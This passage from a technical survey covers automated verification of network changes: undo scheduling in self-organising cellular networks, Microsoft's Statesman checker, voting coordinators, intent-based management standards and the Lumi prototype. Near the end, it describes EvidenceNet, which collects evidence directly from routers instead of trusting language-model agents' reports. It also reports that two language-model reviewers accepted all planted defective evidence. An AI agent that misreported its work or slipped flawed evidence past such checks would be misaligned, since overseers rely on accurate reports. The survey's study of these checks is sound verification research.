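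The smoothed verification method was tested in a simulated 4G network of 32 cells, with 1,500 users on 50 square kilometres. Nine cells started with outdated antenna tilts and full transmission power, and the tilt, power and handover functions had twelve rounds, each representing 100 minutes, to repair the coverage. The simulation was run seven times. With two earlier verification methods, undo requests interrupted the repair, and the scores of the two most affected areas fluctuated until the end without returning to normal. The smoothed method did not interrupt the functions after the fourth round and gave the best performance of the three.

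This is good evidence that undoing changes too quickly does harm, though in this scenario the optimising functions were heading in the right direction. When a change is wrong, waiting as long prolongs the damage, and two bad rounds already take more than three hours. The simulation's baseline for normal performance also came from a run with optimal settings, which an operator doesn't have. The three indicators don't include load, so in the restaurant example the method could undo the load balancer's change because handovers got worse, but nothing would trigger it to undo the reset that crowded cell A again.

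### When undo requests collide

Undoing a change is harder when several cells change around the same time. Suppose cells 1, 3 and 5 receive new settings, and cells 2 and 4 then degrade. Cell 2 neighbours cells 1 and 3, and cell 4 neighbours all three changed cells. Any of the three changes could be the cause, so the requests to undo them collide. Undoing all of them would probably restore service but might discard two good changes. The alternative is to undo the most likely cause first, wait for new measurements, and undo the next only if the problem persists.

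The process therefore has to assign each undo request to a time slot. Tsvetkov, Sanneck and Carle do this by graph colouring. Each request is a point, and a line joins any two requests that collide. The program uses as few colours as possible while giving joined points different colours. Requests with the same colour can run together. Cells 1, 3 and 5 need three colours and so three slots, while an undo in another town can share a slot with any of them. The largest colour group goes first, so the order depends mainly on the number of requests in each group, not on how badly the cells are doing.

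In a busy district the operator may not have time for three slots. *A Constraint Optimization-Based Resolution of Verification Collisions in Self-Organizing Networks* (2015) presents a method for resolving collisions when slots run short. It merges some requests, chosen by the anomaly scores of the affected cells, at the risk of undoing a harmless change.

*A Steiner Tree-Based Verification Approach for Handling Topology Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (2016), by Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues, gives the undo plans for a real 4G network on two days in 2013. On 28 November the plan put 166 undo requests in the first slot and 2 in the second, and on 4 December it put all 52 in the first. With so many undos at once, the process can't identify which of them helped and is more likely to reverse good changes. Spreading them out would delay the undos that the network urgently needs.

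Switching off a cell to save energy can cause false alarms. Neighbouring cells take on more phones and their measurements depart from the usual pattern, so the checking process may wrongly attribute this to a nearby tilt change. Crowds also cause unusual measurements, as happened at a cell near a city stadium during events. Undoing a setting doesn't help in that case, but switching on extra small cells would.

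Tsvetkov, Ali-Tolppa and colleagues handle small cells separately. They use a Steiner tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that joins certain fixed points, passing through optional points where these reduce the total. The fixed points are mostly the cells that always stay on, the optional points are small cells, and a link's weight depends on load. Their method switches on the small cells in the tree, switches off the others and keeps all small cells out of the undo process. In simulations with 32 large cells, nine small ones and moving crowds, ordinary verification undid harmless tilt changes. The combined method brought the load scores of all sixteen cells under study close to normal.

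The group also tested parts of the approach on data from real networks. *A configuration management assessment method for SON verification* (Tsvetkov, Novaczki and colleagues, 2014) uses such data to recommend whether to accept or reject a change. *A Scoring Method for the Verification of Configuration Changes in Self-Organizing Networks* (2015) rates changes by their effect over time. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa criticise that method because a change with a long run of good scores needs many bad ones before the system considers undoing it. For example, a setting might work for months and then fail after a new tower block goes up.

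### Deployment, approval and 5G

Operators did deploy some of these functions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* reports that rule-based handover optimisation runs on commercial 4G networks and calls it essential to their handover performance. But Korhonen writes that the industry had still not adopted self-organising functions universally. He blames the variety of networks, which often combine equipment from several manufacturers and lack open management interfaces, so suppliers have to tailor each function to each network.

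The gains are poorly documented. Korhonen lists fewer dropped calls, higher speeds and lower costs, but gives no figures. He also warns that switching off a base station can increase energy use, because the remaining users are further from a mast and need stronger signals. *Benefits of Self-Organizing Networks (SON) for Mobile Operators* (2012), by Østerbø and Grøndalen, researchers at the Norwegian operator Telenor, called the functions necessary for future networks. A year later, Ben Jemaa and colleagues, whose project included Telefónica and France Telecom, acknowledged that operators sometimes found the advantages hard to quantify.

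People don't approve the individual changes. Korhonen notes that a large network can have hundreds of thousands of base stations, so an engineer could not review each nightly switch-off. People give their approval earlier, when the operator chooses which functions to switch on and sets their limits and priorities. Much of this resembles Level 3 in TM Forum's table. Ben Jemaa and colleagues report that before operators could trust such a system, they needed common ways to set goals, a clear view of what the functions change and with what effect, and the ability to undo harmful changes.

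3GPP kept the functions in 5G, and its general description of the 5G radio network (TS 38.300) has a chapter on them. Korhonen expects machine learning to improve them, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobility Robustness Optimization* explores replacing rule-based handover optimisation with a learned method. Conflicts like the one over the offset also occur between Open RAN's control applications.

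Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa expected verification to get harder in 5G, because smaller cells mean larger verification areas and more collisions. They proposed that the verification process announce a planned undo to the functions in the area and wait for their replies. A function could accept the undo, or decline it if it needed more steps to reach its target. If it declined, it would have to report which settings it was adjusting and how long this should take. This would prevent many unnecessary undos, but it would also let a function delay the reversal of its own harmful change.

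## Statesman and the checking of changes from several applications at once

The coordinators that researchers designed for cellular networks mostly block conflicts that someone has foreseen, such as two functions changing the same offset. Microsoft took a broader approach in the data centres of Azure, its cloud service, and tested the network that would result from all the accepted changes together. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues describe the system, Statesman, in *A Network-State Management Service* (2014). According to the slides for their talk, Azure grew from a few data centres with thousands of network devices in 2010 to tens of data centres with tens of thousands of devices in 2014.

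### How two safe changes disconnect a pod

The servers in such a data centre stand in racks, and each rack has its own switch, a device that forwards packets much as a router does. The rack switches connect to larger aggregation switches. A group of racks and the aggregation switches above it form a pod, and core routers join the pods. Microsoft built three programs to manage this equipment:

- The upgrade program installs new firmware, the switch's operating software. The switch can't carry traffic during the installation.
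- The failure-mitigation program looks for links that keep corrupting packets, shuts them down and requests a repair.
- The traffic-engineering program chooses paths for the traffic between data centres.

Suppose a pod has two aggregation switches, A and B. Switch A is corrupting packets, so the failure-mitigation program shuts it down because B can carry the traffic. At the same moment, the upgrade program takes B out of service because A is still up. Either change alone would leave the pod connected, but together they cut off every server in it. The traffic-engineering program could also send traffic through a switch just before the upgrade program restarts it, and the packets would be lost. Sun and colleagues offer both cases as illustrations and don't report an outage from either, though the AWS outage of October 2025 did involve a race between two programs writing automated changes.

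If S is the current network and A and B are two changes, S + A and S + B can both satisfy an invariant that S + A + B breaks. This can happen whenever the invariant protects a shared reserve, such as spare links, and each change uses up part of it. Better checks inside each program don't help, because even a flawless verifier would correctly approve each change on the observed network, which doesn't yet include the other change. The gate therefore has to receive both proposals and test the second on a network that already includes the first.

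Sun and colleagues considered combining the programs into one, but thought the result would be too complex and would need extending for every new task. They also rejected direct coordination as a general solution, because each program would have to account for every other program's proposed changes, and modifying one could mean retesting the rest. They made Statesman a separate gate so that the teams could develop their programs independently.

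### Observed, proposed and target states

Statesman represents the network as a list of variables with values, such as the firmware version of a switch or whether a link is on. It keeps three kinds of record:

- The observed state holds the latest values that monitoring programs have collected from the devices.
- A proposed state holds the values that one application requests. Each application writes its own.
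- The target state holds the values that the network should have, after Statesman has merged the proposals it accepted.

The idea for Statesman comes from version control systems such as git, in which programmers copy shared code, edit their copies and submit the edits for merging. Applications can read the observed state, but only a component called the updater can send commands to the switches. In each round, the updater compares the observed state with the target state and translates the differences into commands for each model of switch. It keeps no record of earlier rounds. If a command fails, the difference is still there in the next round and the updater tries again.

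The variables depend on each other in layers. A switch needs power to run firmware, and working firmware before anyone can configure it. Its links depend on that configuration, routing depends on the links, and a path across several switches depends on the routing of each. Statesman uses these dependencies to compute whether each variable is currently "controllable". For example, a switch's configuration is controllable only if the switch has power, can be reached over the management network and is healthy. A switch whose processor has been at 100% for some time does not count as healthy. The upgrade program needs to read only the firmware version and whether that variable is controllable.

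### How the checker decides

A component called the checker merges the proposals. It works in rounds:

1. It reads the observed and target states. If a failure has made some target value impossible to apply, the checker flags that value so that the updater skips it for now.
2. It takes the next proposal and removes any values that are no longer controllable, for instance because a link has gone down since the application read the observed state.
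3. It looks for conflicts between the proposal and the target state. If the target state already includes an upgrade of a switch, a proposal to change that switch's routing conflicts with it, even though the switch is still running.
4. It draws up a graph of the observed network, applies all the pending changes to it (by removing a switch that is due for an upgrade, for example) and tests the invariants on the result.
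5. If the invariants hold, it merges the proposal into the target state. Otherwise it rejects the proposal and records the reason, which the application can read before it proposes something else.

Operators choose between two rules for resolving the conflicts in step 3. Under "last writer wins", the newer value replaces the older one. Under locking, an application first takes a lock on a switch or link, which stops other applications from changing it. A high-priority lock overrides a low-priority one. Microsoft used "last writer wins" inside data centres, where two applications rarely competed for the same variable, and locking on the network between data centres.

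The checker enforces two invariants. The connectivity invariant requires a physical path between every pair of rack switches in a data centre, and from every rack switch to the border routers that lead out of it. The capacity invariant requires 99% of the pairs of rack switches to keep at least 50% of their full capacity, which is the most traffic that the links could carry between the two switches when every link works. Sun and colleagues wanted invariants strict enough to keep most services running and loose enough to permit maintenance. Requiring every switch to be up, for instance, would forbid all upgrades.

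### Two proposals, one refusal

In an example data centre with ten pods, each pod has four racks and four aggregation switches. Every rack has one link to each aggregation switch in its pod, and the core has spare capacity. The 40 racks form 780 pairs. In pod 4, the failure-mitigation program proposes to shut down the link between rack 1 and switch 1, which is corrupting packets, and the upgrade program proposes to upgrade switches 3 and 4 at the same time.

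| Changes applied | Rack 1's working links | Rack 1's capacity | Pairs with at least 50% | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 100% | 780 of 780 | holds |
| Shut the link | 3 | 75% | 780 of 780 | holds |
| Upgrade switches 3 and 4 | 2 | 50% | 780 of 780 | holds |
| Both | 1 | 25% | 741 of 780 (95%) | fails |

The checker accepts whichever proposal it reads first and refuses the other. If it reads the upgrade first, rack 1 keeps using a bad link until the upgrade ends. If it reads the link proposal first, the upgrade has to proceed more slowly. The outcome depends more on the order in which the checker reads the proposals than on how urgent they are. Locks wouldn't change this, because a lock resolves conflicts over a single switch or link, and these proposals concern different ones.

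Microsoft's records include a case in which a link was shut before the upgrade reached its switch. The upgrade program was working through ten pods with four aggregation switches each, and in every pod it kept proposing more switches to upgrade until the checker refused. It upgraded two switches at a time in the first three pods. Then the failure-mitigation program shut a link between a rack and switch 1 in pod 4. The upgrade program had not been told about the fault, but in that pod it upgraded switches 1 and 2 together, then switch 3, then switch 4. It could upgrade the first two together because the rack had already lost its link to switch 1. In pod 5 it went back to upgrading two at a time.

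### Deployment and incidents

By the time of the paper, Microsoft had run Statesman in ten data centres for several months. The system managed 1.5 million variables, 394,000 of them in the largest data centre. Two of the applications were in production, and the traffic-engineering program was still a pilot. One checker handled each data centre, and another handled the border routers and the links between data centres. In most data centres, a round of checking took between 0.5 and 7.6 seconds. According to the paper's introduction, a round took under 10 seconds even in the largest data centre, but in a smaller and more complex one, the slowest 1% of rounds took 11.2 seconds or more.

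The checking added little delay. In one test, the team made a link drop packets and timed how long Statesman and the failure-mitigation program took to shut the link down. On average, the checker took 0.28% of that time and the updater's commands to the switch took 57.7%. Most of the rest was spent waiting, because each component ran only every five seconds. Even so, Sun and colleagues recommend that applications act over minutes rather than seconds, which rules out loops that steer traffic inside the data plane.

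On the network between data centres, the upgrade program takes a high-priority lock on a border router before upgrading it. The traffic-engineering program then can't renew its low-priority lock and moves its traffic elsewhere. The upgrade program waits until the router carries no traffic, upgrades it and releases the lock. Operators previously had to arrange a maintenance window for this. However, the wait is part of the upgrade program's own code, and the paper describes no rule in the checker that would have stopped a program from restarting a router that still carried traffic.

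The paper also describes a firmware rollout to about 250 switches over roughly 100 hours. The team upgraded a quarter of them first and continued once it was confident in the new version, which is the only human approval mentioned in the rollout. One switch took four hours because its memory was full, and Statesman retried until enough space was free. A few others became unstable after the upgrade, and Statesman kept retrying until they were stable.

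In the third incident, operators took an upgraded switch out of service, reset it by hand to its factory firmware and put it back. Statesman detected that the firmware differed from the target version and installed the new firmware again. Sun and colleagues present this as a successful recovery from failure. But if the operators had reset the switch because the new firmware was faulty, Statesman would have brought the fault back. Rolling back in this design requires changing the target state, so someone has to propose the old version. The checker treats that proposal like any other, and could reject an urgent rollback that would take too many switches out of service.

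### Pricing and voting

Two other systems address the same problem in software-defined networks, where a central controller program manages many switches. Both leave the choice to the modules, the separate programs that run on the controller.

In *Corybantic*, AuYoung, Banerjee and colleagues (2013) propose that modules evaluate each other's changes in rounds. Some modules first propose small changes, such as turning off a switch. Every module then assigns each proposal a value, ideally in dollars. The coordinator adds up the values and picks the proposal with the highest total, provided that total is positive, and the affected modules carry it out. Wang reproduces the scheme in *Corybantic and Athens*, a set of lecture slides from Temple University.

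Suppose, using invented figures, that the power module values a proposal to switch off an aggregation switch at night at $30 in saved electricity. The bandwidth module values it at −$10 and the fault-tolerance module at −$15, so the total is +$5 and the switch goes off. If the fault-tolerance module's developer had assumed that outages cost twice as much, that module's value would be −$30 and the switch would stay on. Corybantic guarantees only that the winning proposal has the highest total according to the modules' own figures. A module wins more often if its developer inflates its figures, and an honest but poor estimate can do the same damage.

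Athens, which much of the same team presented a year later, replaces prices with votes. In *Democratic Resolution of Resource Conflicts Between SDN Control Programs*, AuYoung, Ma and colleagues (2014) choose the voting method based on two properties of the modules. Precision is how accurately a module can compare proposals, and parity is how easily the scores of different modules can be put on one scale. The group's patent application, *Network Resource Allocation Proposals* (AuYoung, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017), describes the options. If the modules have both properties, the coordinator can add up their scores. If they have only precision, each module spreads a fixed number of votes over the proposals. If some modules lack precision, each module only has to indicate which of two proposals it prefers, and the coordinator compares all the pairs.

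In one of the paper's examples, which Wang reproduces, a customer requests five virtual machines (rented computers that exist in software) in a data centre with four racks. The fault-tolerance module spreads them over all four racks, so at least three survive the loss of any rack. The bandwidth module puts all five in one rack, which uses no capacity on the links above the rack, but all five would fail if the rack did. Suppose there is also a compromise proposal and each module has 100 votes. If each gives 60 to its own proposal and 40 to the compromise, the compromise wins with 80. If the fault-tolerance module instead gives all 100 to its own proposal, that proposal wins with 100, against 60 for the bandwidth module's proposal and 40 for the compromise. The modules can keep their objectives private, which helps when they come from different developers, but this privacy also makes tactical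 voting harder to detect.

The 2014 paper reports better allocations than fixed priorities or taking turns, but neither system rules out a dangerous outcome. Both choose one proposal at a time, so with switches A and B, the modules could evaluate the second shutdown with the first already in place. But the pod stays connected only if some module gives enough weight to connectivity and the others don't outweigh it. In the patent application, the coordinator can screen proposals against network policies before the vote, and an invariant would belong in that step.

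Statesman can protect its two invariants even from dishonest applications, because the checker computes them from its own records. Everything else depends on applications behaving well. Under "last writer wins", the most persistent program prevails, and a program that never releases a high-priority lock can block the others indefinitely. Wang's slides also list the criticism that Statesman resolves conflicts without regard to network performance. In the worked example, it would accept the upgrade over the repair just because the upgrade came first. Sun and colleagues accept some loss of performance in exchange for simpler programs. *Toward Systematic Detection and Resolution of Network Control Conflicts* (Volpano, Sun and Xie, 2014) criticises Corybantic as too coarse because it doesn't model the combined objectives of several control functions. It proposes describing each function as a finite-state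 transducer, a simple machine that changes state and produces an output for each input.

### Gaps in the check

Neither of Statesman's two handwritten invariants considers routing, because operators sometimes separate customers' racks on purpose. The mistyped 10.200 at the four-site company would therefore pass. According to the Statesman paper, a rule against loops and lost packets would be easy to add, and network verifiers are a possible source of such checks. The capacity invariant also ignores traffic. If a pod is using 70% of its capacity, the checker still lets an upgrade halve that capacity, and the pod drops packets. In a large data centre with 1,000 racks, the 99% threshold would let five racks fall to a quarter of their capacity, because the pairs that include them make up just under 1% of the total.

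The observed state is also never quite current. Some applications read copies up to five minutes old, and the checker catches many of the resulting errors by comparing proposals with newer data. But if a cable fails just after the monitors' last reading, the checker may approve an upgrade that takes down the only other path. In the next round it would find that the target state breaks an invariant and have the updater skip the change, which is too late if the switch has already gone down. The checker also tests the network only as it would be after all pending changes, so it can miss a brief loss of connection if the updater shuts one link before it opens another. Even with a rule against loops, it would miss a temporary one like the loop between West and South.

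A stricter checker would close some of these gaps but also refuse more changes. If it refuses an urgent repair, an engineer can log in to the switch and make the change by hand, as the operators did when they reset the firmware. The monitors will detect the change, but nothing will have tested it beforehand, and the updater may then reverse it. Sun and colleagues report no case of anyone bypassing a refusal, but they do list the drawbacks of blocking an application as a factor in setting the capacity thresholds.

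### Several agents with separate permissions

More recent work deals with language-model agents that share one network. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) restrict each agent to its own part of the network, which in their prototype is a single router. This limits the damage one agent can do, but it also means no agent can tell whether the network as a whole works. Their system, EvidenceNet, decides whether a joint change has succeeded. A contract lists the observations the system needs, including the router that must supply each one, the exact command and the result that counts as a pass. Software collects these observations directly instead of relying on the agents' reports. Any observation from before the latest configuration command counts as stale.

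The researchers replayed the commands from 45 agent runs on emulated routers. The change had worked in 32 runs and failed in 13, and EvidenceNet's verdict matched that of a separate evaluator in all 45. A version that used only the record of commands accepted none of the 32 successful runs. In a second test, the researchers supplied 27 observations that looked right but were stale, substituted or from the wrong router. EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected all of them, while a check of the content alone accepted them all.

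EvidenceNet also has a language model review the evidence, but this step performed badly. The researchers planted four kinds of visible defect that the fixed rules didn't cover, such as an observation contradicted by a later one. Two models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered sets of evidence. A simple program written to catch those four kinds rejected all 24, though it would miss any other kind. Larger models might do better, but the result supports keeping known rules in ordinary code.

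EvidenceNet addresses a different problem from Statesman's. Before a change, it checks only that the agent is allowed to perform that type of operation on that router. If two agents each shut down one of a pod's two aggregation switches, both changes would pass, and the servers would go offline before the gate blocked the work from being marked complete. EvidenceNet then allows the agents one round of repairs and stops if that fails. The prototype also can't detect configuration changes made outside its interfaces.

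## The intent lifecycle in IRTF, ETSI and 3GPP documents

Statesman tests whether a change breaks an invariant, but not whether the change achieves what the operator wanted. Several standards bodies have described systems that start from the operator's goal, called the intent, and keep working to meet it until someone withdraws it. Clemm and colleagues define intent in RFC 9315, the basic text. It records the consensus of the network management group of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF) and is not an Internet standard. Documents from ETSI and 3GPP describe the data records and commands that a supplier would need to build such a system.

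### What counts as an intent

Clemm and colleagues reserve the word "intent" for statements about outcomes. One of their examples is to use as much of the network's capacity as possible, even at the expense of delay and lost packets, unless service falls 20% or more below its historical average. This gives a goal, a trade-off and a limit, and leaves the method to the system. "When a link passes a given load, raise an alert" is a rule rather than an intent, and "set up a private connection from A to B over path P" is a service configuration.

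A rule specifies what a device should do in certain conditions but not why, so when two rules conflict, a person or an outside program has to decide which one to follow. An intent can include guidance for resolving such conflicts, as the 20% limit does.

Suppliers have stretched the meaning of "intent". Clemm and colleagues complain that the industry uses such terms "loosely and inconsistently", and they call the relabelling of older ideas "intent-washing". They give the example of the interface through which applications instruct a central network controller, which is often called an "intent interface". They accept that the wider usage sometimes helps people relate old concepts to new ones, but they propose more specific names: operational intent for the original meaning, rule intent for policy rules, service intent for the description of a service a customer orders, and flow intent for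 a performance target for one stream of traffic. A supplier can still leave out the qualifier and sell a rule engine as intent-based.

The standards bodies are also inconsistent about what an intent is. ETSI's *Intent-driven autonomous networks* (2024) gives "Rehome cell x to RNC B" as an example of an intent. This moves one named cell to one named controller, which is close to what Clemm and colleagues classify as configuration rather than intent. According to ETSI's summary of RFC 9316, the IRTF group's document on classifying intents, an intent can also be transient, in which case it has no lifecycle.

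RFC 9315 sets out six main principles for an intent-based system:

- Single source of truth: the system keeps the validated intents in one place and compares the state of the network with them.
- One touch but not one shot: the user hands over an intent once, but the system may first ask questions to make it precise.
- Autonomy and supervision: the system chooses its own methods within its area and reports what the user needs to know.
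- Learning: the system works out how to reach a goal and improves with experience.
- Capability exposure: the system has a description of what the network can do, so that it can match goals to it.
- Outcomes: users think about results and can ignore the equipment.

### One intent from start to finish

Suppose a hospital rents a network slice, a share of a mobile network with its own performance targets, to connect its patient monitors. A service manager at the operator enters the request "keep the hospital's monitors responsive". Clemm and colleagues use "user" for the operator's staff, not its customers, so the manager is the user here. Clemm and colleagues divide the work into fulfilment, which puts the intent into effect, and assurance, which checks whether the network complies and corrects it if not. The first three rows of the table are fulfilment and the other four are assurance. The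 figures are invented.

| Stage | What happens | Data that exists afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Take in | The system asks how responsive, and the manager answers | A confirmed intent: latency (delay) below 10 ms from end to end |
| Translate | The system divides the 10 ms among the parts of the network and chooses routes | A plan: radio 5 ms, transport links 2 ms, core network 2 ms |
| Orchestrate | The system sends settings to the devices in a suitable order | New configurations and a record of which devices accepted them |
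| Monitor | Probes time packets in each part | Raw measurements: 5 ms, 5 ms and 2 ms |
| Assess | The system compares the total with the intent | A verdict: 12 ms, target missed, transport at fault |
| Correct | The system makes a new plan and applies it | Changed routes and settings |
| Report | The system summarises the result | A message to the manager: target missed for six minutes, now met |

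Here a damaged cable has forced packets onto a detour, which raised the transport delay from 2 ms to 5 ms. The system finds a shorter detour that takes 4 ms. It also reserves more radio capacity for the hospital, which cuts the radio delay from 5 ms to 3 ms. The new total delay is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 ms.

The question in the first stage needs a careful answer. If the manager means an average below 10 ms, one packet in twenty can take 50 ms while the others take 7 ms. If she means every packet, the network may be unable to comply.

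The stages form two loops. The inner loop runs from monitoring through assessment to a new plan and new settings, then back to monitoring. Clemm and colleagues describe it as completely autonomic, meaning no person is involved. The inner loop counters intent drift, in which a network that once met an intent gradually stops doing so. The outer loop passes through the report and the manager, who can change or withdraw the intent. For example, if no combination of routes and radio capacity gets below 10 ms, she could accept 15 ms or pay for another link.

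An intent stays in force until someone withdraws it, so a wrong one keeps doing harm. If the manager had entered 1 ms instead of 10 ms, the inner loop could go on taking capacity from other customers to pursue a target it can't reach. Clemm and colleagues discuss this danger as a security concern and suggest safeguards that include detecting harmful behaviour, returning automatically to an earlier safe state and containing errors before automation multiplies them. They present these safeguards as optional.

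### Owners, handlers and states

ETSI calls the two parties the intent owner and the intent handler. The owner issues the intent and is normally the only party that may change or delete it. The handler decides how to fulfil the intent and can reject it, but can't alter it. In the hospital's case, a handler for the whole network receives the intent. It then becomes the owner of three smaller intents, which it sends to the handlers for the radio, transport and core parts.

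An intent contains targets, each with an attribute, a condition and a value, such as "latency, less than, 10 ms". A context uses the same three fields to describe when a target applies. In an ETSI example, an owner wants fewer than 2% of radio connections to fail when the load is above 50%. If the intent doesn't mark the load as context, the software handling it could treat the load as a second target and try to keep it above 50%.

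The handler keeps each intent in one of six states:

- Received: the intent has arrived, and the handler may check whether it is feasible.
- Accepted: the handler has taken the intent on, in some cases although it can't meet every expectation.
- Fulfilled: measurements show that the network meets every expectation. The hospital's intent is in this state at 9 ms.
- NotFulfilled: the network misses at least one expectation, as at 12 ms.
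- Suspended: the intent is on hold, for instance because the owner has deactivated it while a ward is closed.
- Terminated: the handler has stopped pursuing the intent and is cleaning up. This need not restore the configuration that the network had before.

Every handler must let owners create, read, update and delete intents. ETSI also describes optional operations for negotiation. With "feasibility", the owner asks what would happen if it issued a certain intent. With "best", it asks for the best performance available, such as the lowest latency the hospital could have today. With "judge", the handler sends the owner several possible outcomes, and the owner ranks them.

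The judge operation is the closest of these to human approval, but it differs from an engineer's review. The owner sees only the expected results, such as "9 ms with half the video quality", and not the actions that would produce them, because ETSI assumes the owner couldn't understand those actions. If the owner doesn't answer, the handler makes the choice itself, whereas a confirmed commit is reversed if no confirmation arrives.

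ETSI's *Intent-driven Closed Loops* (2024) is a binding specification, whereas the earlier document is a study. The specification connects intents to the automation that carries them out. The handler converts an intent into the goal of one or more closed loops, using existing loops or assembling new ones, and converts the loops' status into reports for the owner. It must report immediately if the service gets worse than the intent allows.

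ETSI points out that a fully intent-driven system performs only operations that serve some intent, so the operator has to write down even common-sense goals. Unless another intent protects emergency calls, a handler might take too much capacity from them to speed up a hospital's monitors, which no engineer would do.

### Conflicts between intents

ETSI distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a syntax-level conflict, two parts of one intent contradict each other as written, as when one part asks for less than 5 Mbps per phone and another for more than 8 Mbps in the same cell. In an action-level conflict, the stated goals are compatible, but the handler would have to take incompatible actions, such as switching a power-saving function on for one intent and off for another. In an impact-level conflict, the handler can carry out both actions, but one undermines the effect of the other, as when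 an antenna adjustment improves coverage while power saving reduces it.

A program can find a syntax-level conflict by reading the intent, but other conflicts depend on circumstances. In ETSI's example, whether a minimum bandwidth objective and a maximum cost objective are compatible depends on the state of the network. The handler detects any conflict between them only when it looks for a solution.

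ETSI suggests resolving conflicts between intents by priority, averaging or weighted averaging. Averaging doesn't always make sense, because the midpoint between targets of less than 5 Mbps and more than 8 Mbps is 6.5 Mbps, which meets neither, and a power-saving switch can only be on or off. An owner can rank its own intents but can't demand priority over another owner's.

The specification also allows utility functions, which state how much an owner values each level of service. Suppose the hospital shares a congested link with a bus company, whose target is at most 20 ms. The hospital's utility is 1 as long as its target is met and falls by 0.4 for each millisecond above 10. The bus company's falls by only 0.05 for each millisecond above 20. The handler has two options:

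| Option | Hospital | Bus company | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the hospital | 9 ms, utility 1.0 | 26 ms, utility 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Favour the bus company | 12 ms, utility 0.2 | 20 ms, utility 1.0 | 1.2 |

The handler favours the hospital, but each owner supplies its own utility function. If the bus company claims that its utility falls by 0.2 per millisecond, its utility at 26 ms drops to zero, the totals become 1.0 and 1.2, and the hospital loses. The ban on claiming priority over other owners does little if an owner can get the same result by submitting a steeper function. Corybantic's dollar values have the same weakness. The losing owner can't easily contest the result either, because the handler reports only that the service has got worse, without describing the conflict.

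### The 3GPP and TM Forum versions

3GPP specifies intents for mobile networks in TS 28.312. According to a presentation by 3GPP (2024), a study of possible uses came out in September 2020 and the first version of the specification in June 2022. The specification's record of an intent closely resembles ETSI's, with expectations, targets and contexts, and the basic operations are similar.

However, in 3GPP's *Procedures for intent management*, from Release 17, the handler creates the intent as a record and confirms this to the owner before checking whether the intent is feasible. If it is, the handler starts work on the network. A confirmation therefore means that the system has stored the hospital manager's 10 ms target, not that the network can meet it. In ETSI's version, a handler that rejects an intent never creates the record.

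Later releases developed the check. 3GPP lists feasibility checks, intent reports and conflict management among the features it studied for Release 18, and its *TS 28.312 V18.1.0* (2023) has a separate clause on feasibility. Under 3GPP's *Update use case, requirements and solution for intent feasibility check*, a proposed amendment to Release 19, an intent's owner can request a check, and the handler should list the targets it can't meet. The manager could then learn that the network can't meet her 10 ms target but can meet the others. ETSI published the Release 19 specification in April 2026 as *Intent driven management services for mobile networks*.

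TM Forum's interface, as ETSI summarises it, has only three mandatory operations: set, remove and report. The handler sends reports without waiting for a request, because only the handler has information about progress, and the owner specifies how often or after which events it should do so. Further procedures, including "probe", "best" and "judge", are optional. TM Forum also requires every part of an intent to be measurable, so a term such as "responsive" would have to be expressed as a number.

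### When a change is checked, and how

The documents describe checks at three points, two of them before the network changes. When a handler receives an intent, it can optionally check whether the intent is feasible. This tests the goal rather than the change. In ETSI's specification, the handler does this by estimating the result itself, so the handler that will carry out the intent also judges whether it can.

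Once the handler has candidate actions, it can look for conflicts among them. ETSI also describes trying them on a network digital twin, a model of the particular network that is kept in sync with it. The handler applies a candidate to the twin, measures the simulated result and revises the plan until it is satisfactory before changing the real network. This is the nearest equivalent to a gate, but ETSI presents it as a useful technique and doesn't include it in any of the specification's fifteen numbered requirements. ETSI's study separately suggests testing handlers with sample intents in a sandbox, on a twin or on part of the live network. These tests can reveal a bad handler before the operator relies on it, but they don't check each later change.

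After the change, the system compares measurements with the intent. This is the only check Clemm and colleagues build into the lifecycle itself, apart from the dialogue that makes the intent precise. It would detect a slow hospital slice only after the monitors had slowed down.

Neither RFC 9315 nor the two ETSI documents require a formal proof, and 3GPP's procedure starts work once the result is "feasible". ETSI calls an intent a "formal specification" in the sense that it uses a defined vocabulary that machines can process. The ETSI specification also allows the owner and handler to record an intent as a smart contract, a program stored on a shared ledger that nobody can secretly alter. This protects the record of their agreement but does not prove anything about the network.

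A proof would be possible for some intents. If the hospital also wanted no other customer's packets to reach its monitors, a network verifier could check the planned configurations for this before the orchestration stage. It could not prove that the network would meet the 10 ms requirement, because that depends on traffic and radio conditions. These documents allow an operator to add a verifier but do not require one.

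More recently, the IRTF group has discussed a 2026 draft by Cui and colleagues on language-model agents. The draft requires software checks and an engineer's decision before a change, but it starts from a task and a proposed configuration, so it leaves the engineer to judge whether that configuration serves the original intent.

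## From an operator's sentence to a policy: Lumi and its successors

Lumi is a research prototype that handles the translation stage of RFC 9315's lifecycle for requests in ordinary English. *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management* (Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues, 2021) describes its design for university campuses, where a small staff may have to turn written policies into commands for many devices. Lumi changes nothing until the person who made the request confirms the translation.

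### One request, stage by stage

Suppose the operator types "Inspect traffic for the dorm". Lumi handles the request in four stages:

| Stage | What Lumi does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Labels the words that matter | middlebox: dpi; target: dorm |
| Assemble | Writes the labels as an intent in Nile | add middlebox('dpi') for endpoint('dorm') |
| Confirm | Shows the Nile text and asks whether it is right | The operator's yes or no |
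| Deploy | Looks up the dorm's addresses and writes a program for the network | Packets addressed to 10.1.2.0/24 pass through the inspection device |

A middlebox is a device that processes traffic between its source and destination, and "dpi" stands for deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of packets. Nile (Network Intent Language) is a small formal language that resembles English. Jacobs and colleagues argue that confirming a Nile intent is much easier than writing one, just as people can understand sentences they couldn't compose.

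For the extraction, one neural network reads the sentence from left to right and another reads it from right to left. A statistical model then labels each word. The same word can need different labels. For example, "from" introduces a service in "Block traffic from YouTube" and a place in "Block traffic from the dorms", so Lumi treats the two uses as separate patterns. If a request lacks something that Nile's grammar requires, Lumi asks for it. For example, "Please add a firewall" lacks a target.

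The operator can also correct a translation. In the paper's example, Lumi turns "Inspect traffic for students in the dorms" into an intent for all students, leaving out the dorms. The operator rejects it, names the missing word and identifies it as a location. Lumi adds the corrected example to its training data and retrains the model. Lumi requires confirmation of every translation, regardless of the model's confidence.

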